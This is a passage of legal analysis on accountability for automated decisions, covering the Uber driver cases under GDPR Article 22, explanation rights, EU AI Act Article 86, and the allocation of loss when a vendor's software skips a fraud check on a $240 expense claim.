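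A company that relies on human review of suspected fraud should log who did the review and what they examined, as Uber's dispute with its drivers shows. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* describes drivers who lost their accounts, and much of their income, over alleged fraud without any personal contact. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account that a risk team had made the decisions, because the drivers had not contested it (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The appeal court disagreed in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati, it found that the decisions about three drivers were fully automated and broke EU data-protection law, and that Uber had not adequately shown what humans did. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in October 2023 for failing to comply.

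The law at issue, Article 22 of the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Even where a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Dismissal for fraud is surely significant enough, but a refused $240 claim may not be.

For these decisions, the GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling in favour of a customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The company must explain which personal data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A replay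 measures this. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which will weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

The EU AI Act adds a narrower right in *Article 86*, which entitles people to a clear explanation of the role that most of the high-risk systems in Annex III play in significant decisions that rely on them. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the postponed rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then, and the right probably doesn't cover an expense assistant.

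### Who bears the loss when nobody checked

The employee might argue that the company is solely to blame for paying $240 based on a photograph. English courts have long been unsympathetic to this argument. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a buyer misled about a solicitor's income could withdraw from the deal even though he had not properly examined papers that would have revealed the truth. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), a bank had paid against a shipping document with a false date, and the House of Lords refused to reduce the bank's damages for its own share of the blame. Other countries' rules may differ. Both rulings also concern the person who made the false statement, so they don't settle how an operator should share the loss with its software vendor or insurer.

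Responsibility depends partly on whether anyone had a duty to check the data. Du and Chen's system reports its findings under the headings of negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. It can count the failure to take a required action as a cause. If the company's policy required a bank statement and the vendor's software skipped that check, the vendor may have breached a duty. If the policy accepted a receipt alone, the software did what the company asked.

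Replay can't determine how to divide the loss between the lie and the failed check. Correcting the lie would have stopped the payment, and so would a working check, so Du and Chen's method would give each the full grade of 1. The Shapley value would give each one half. A contract could reasonably use either figure or neither, so the operator should agree with its vendor in advance on who must check what and who pays if a check never runs.
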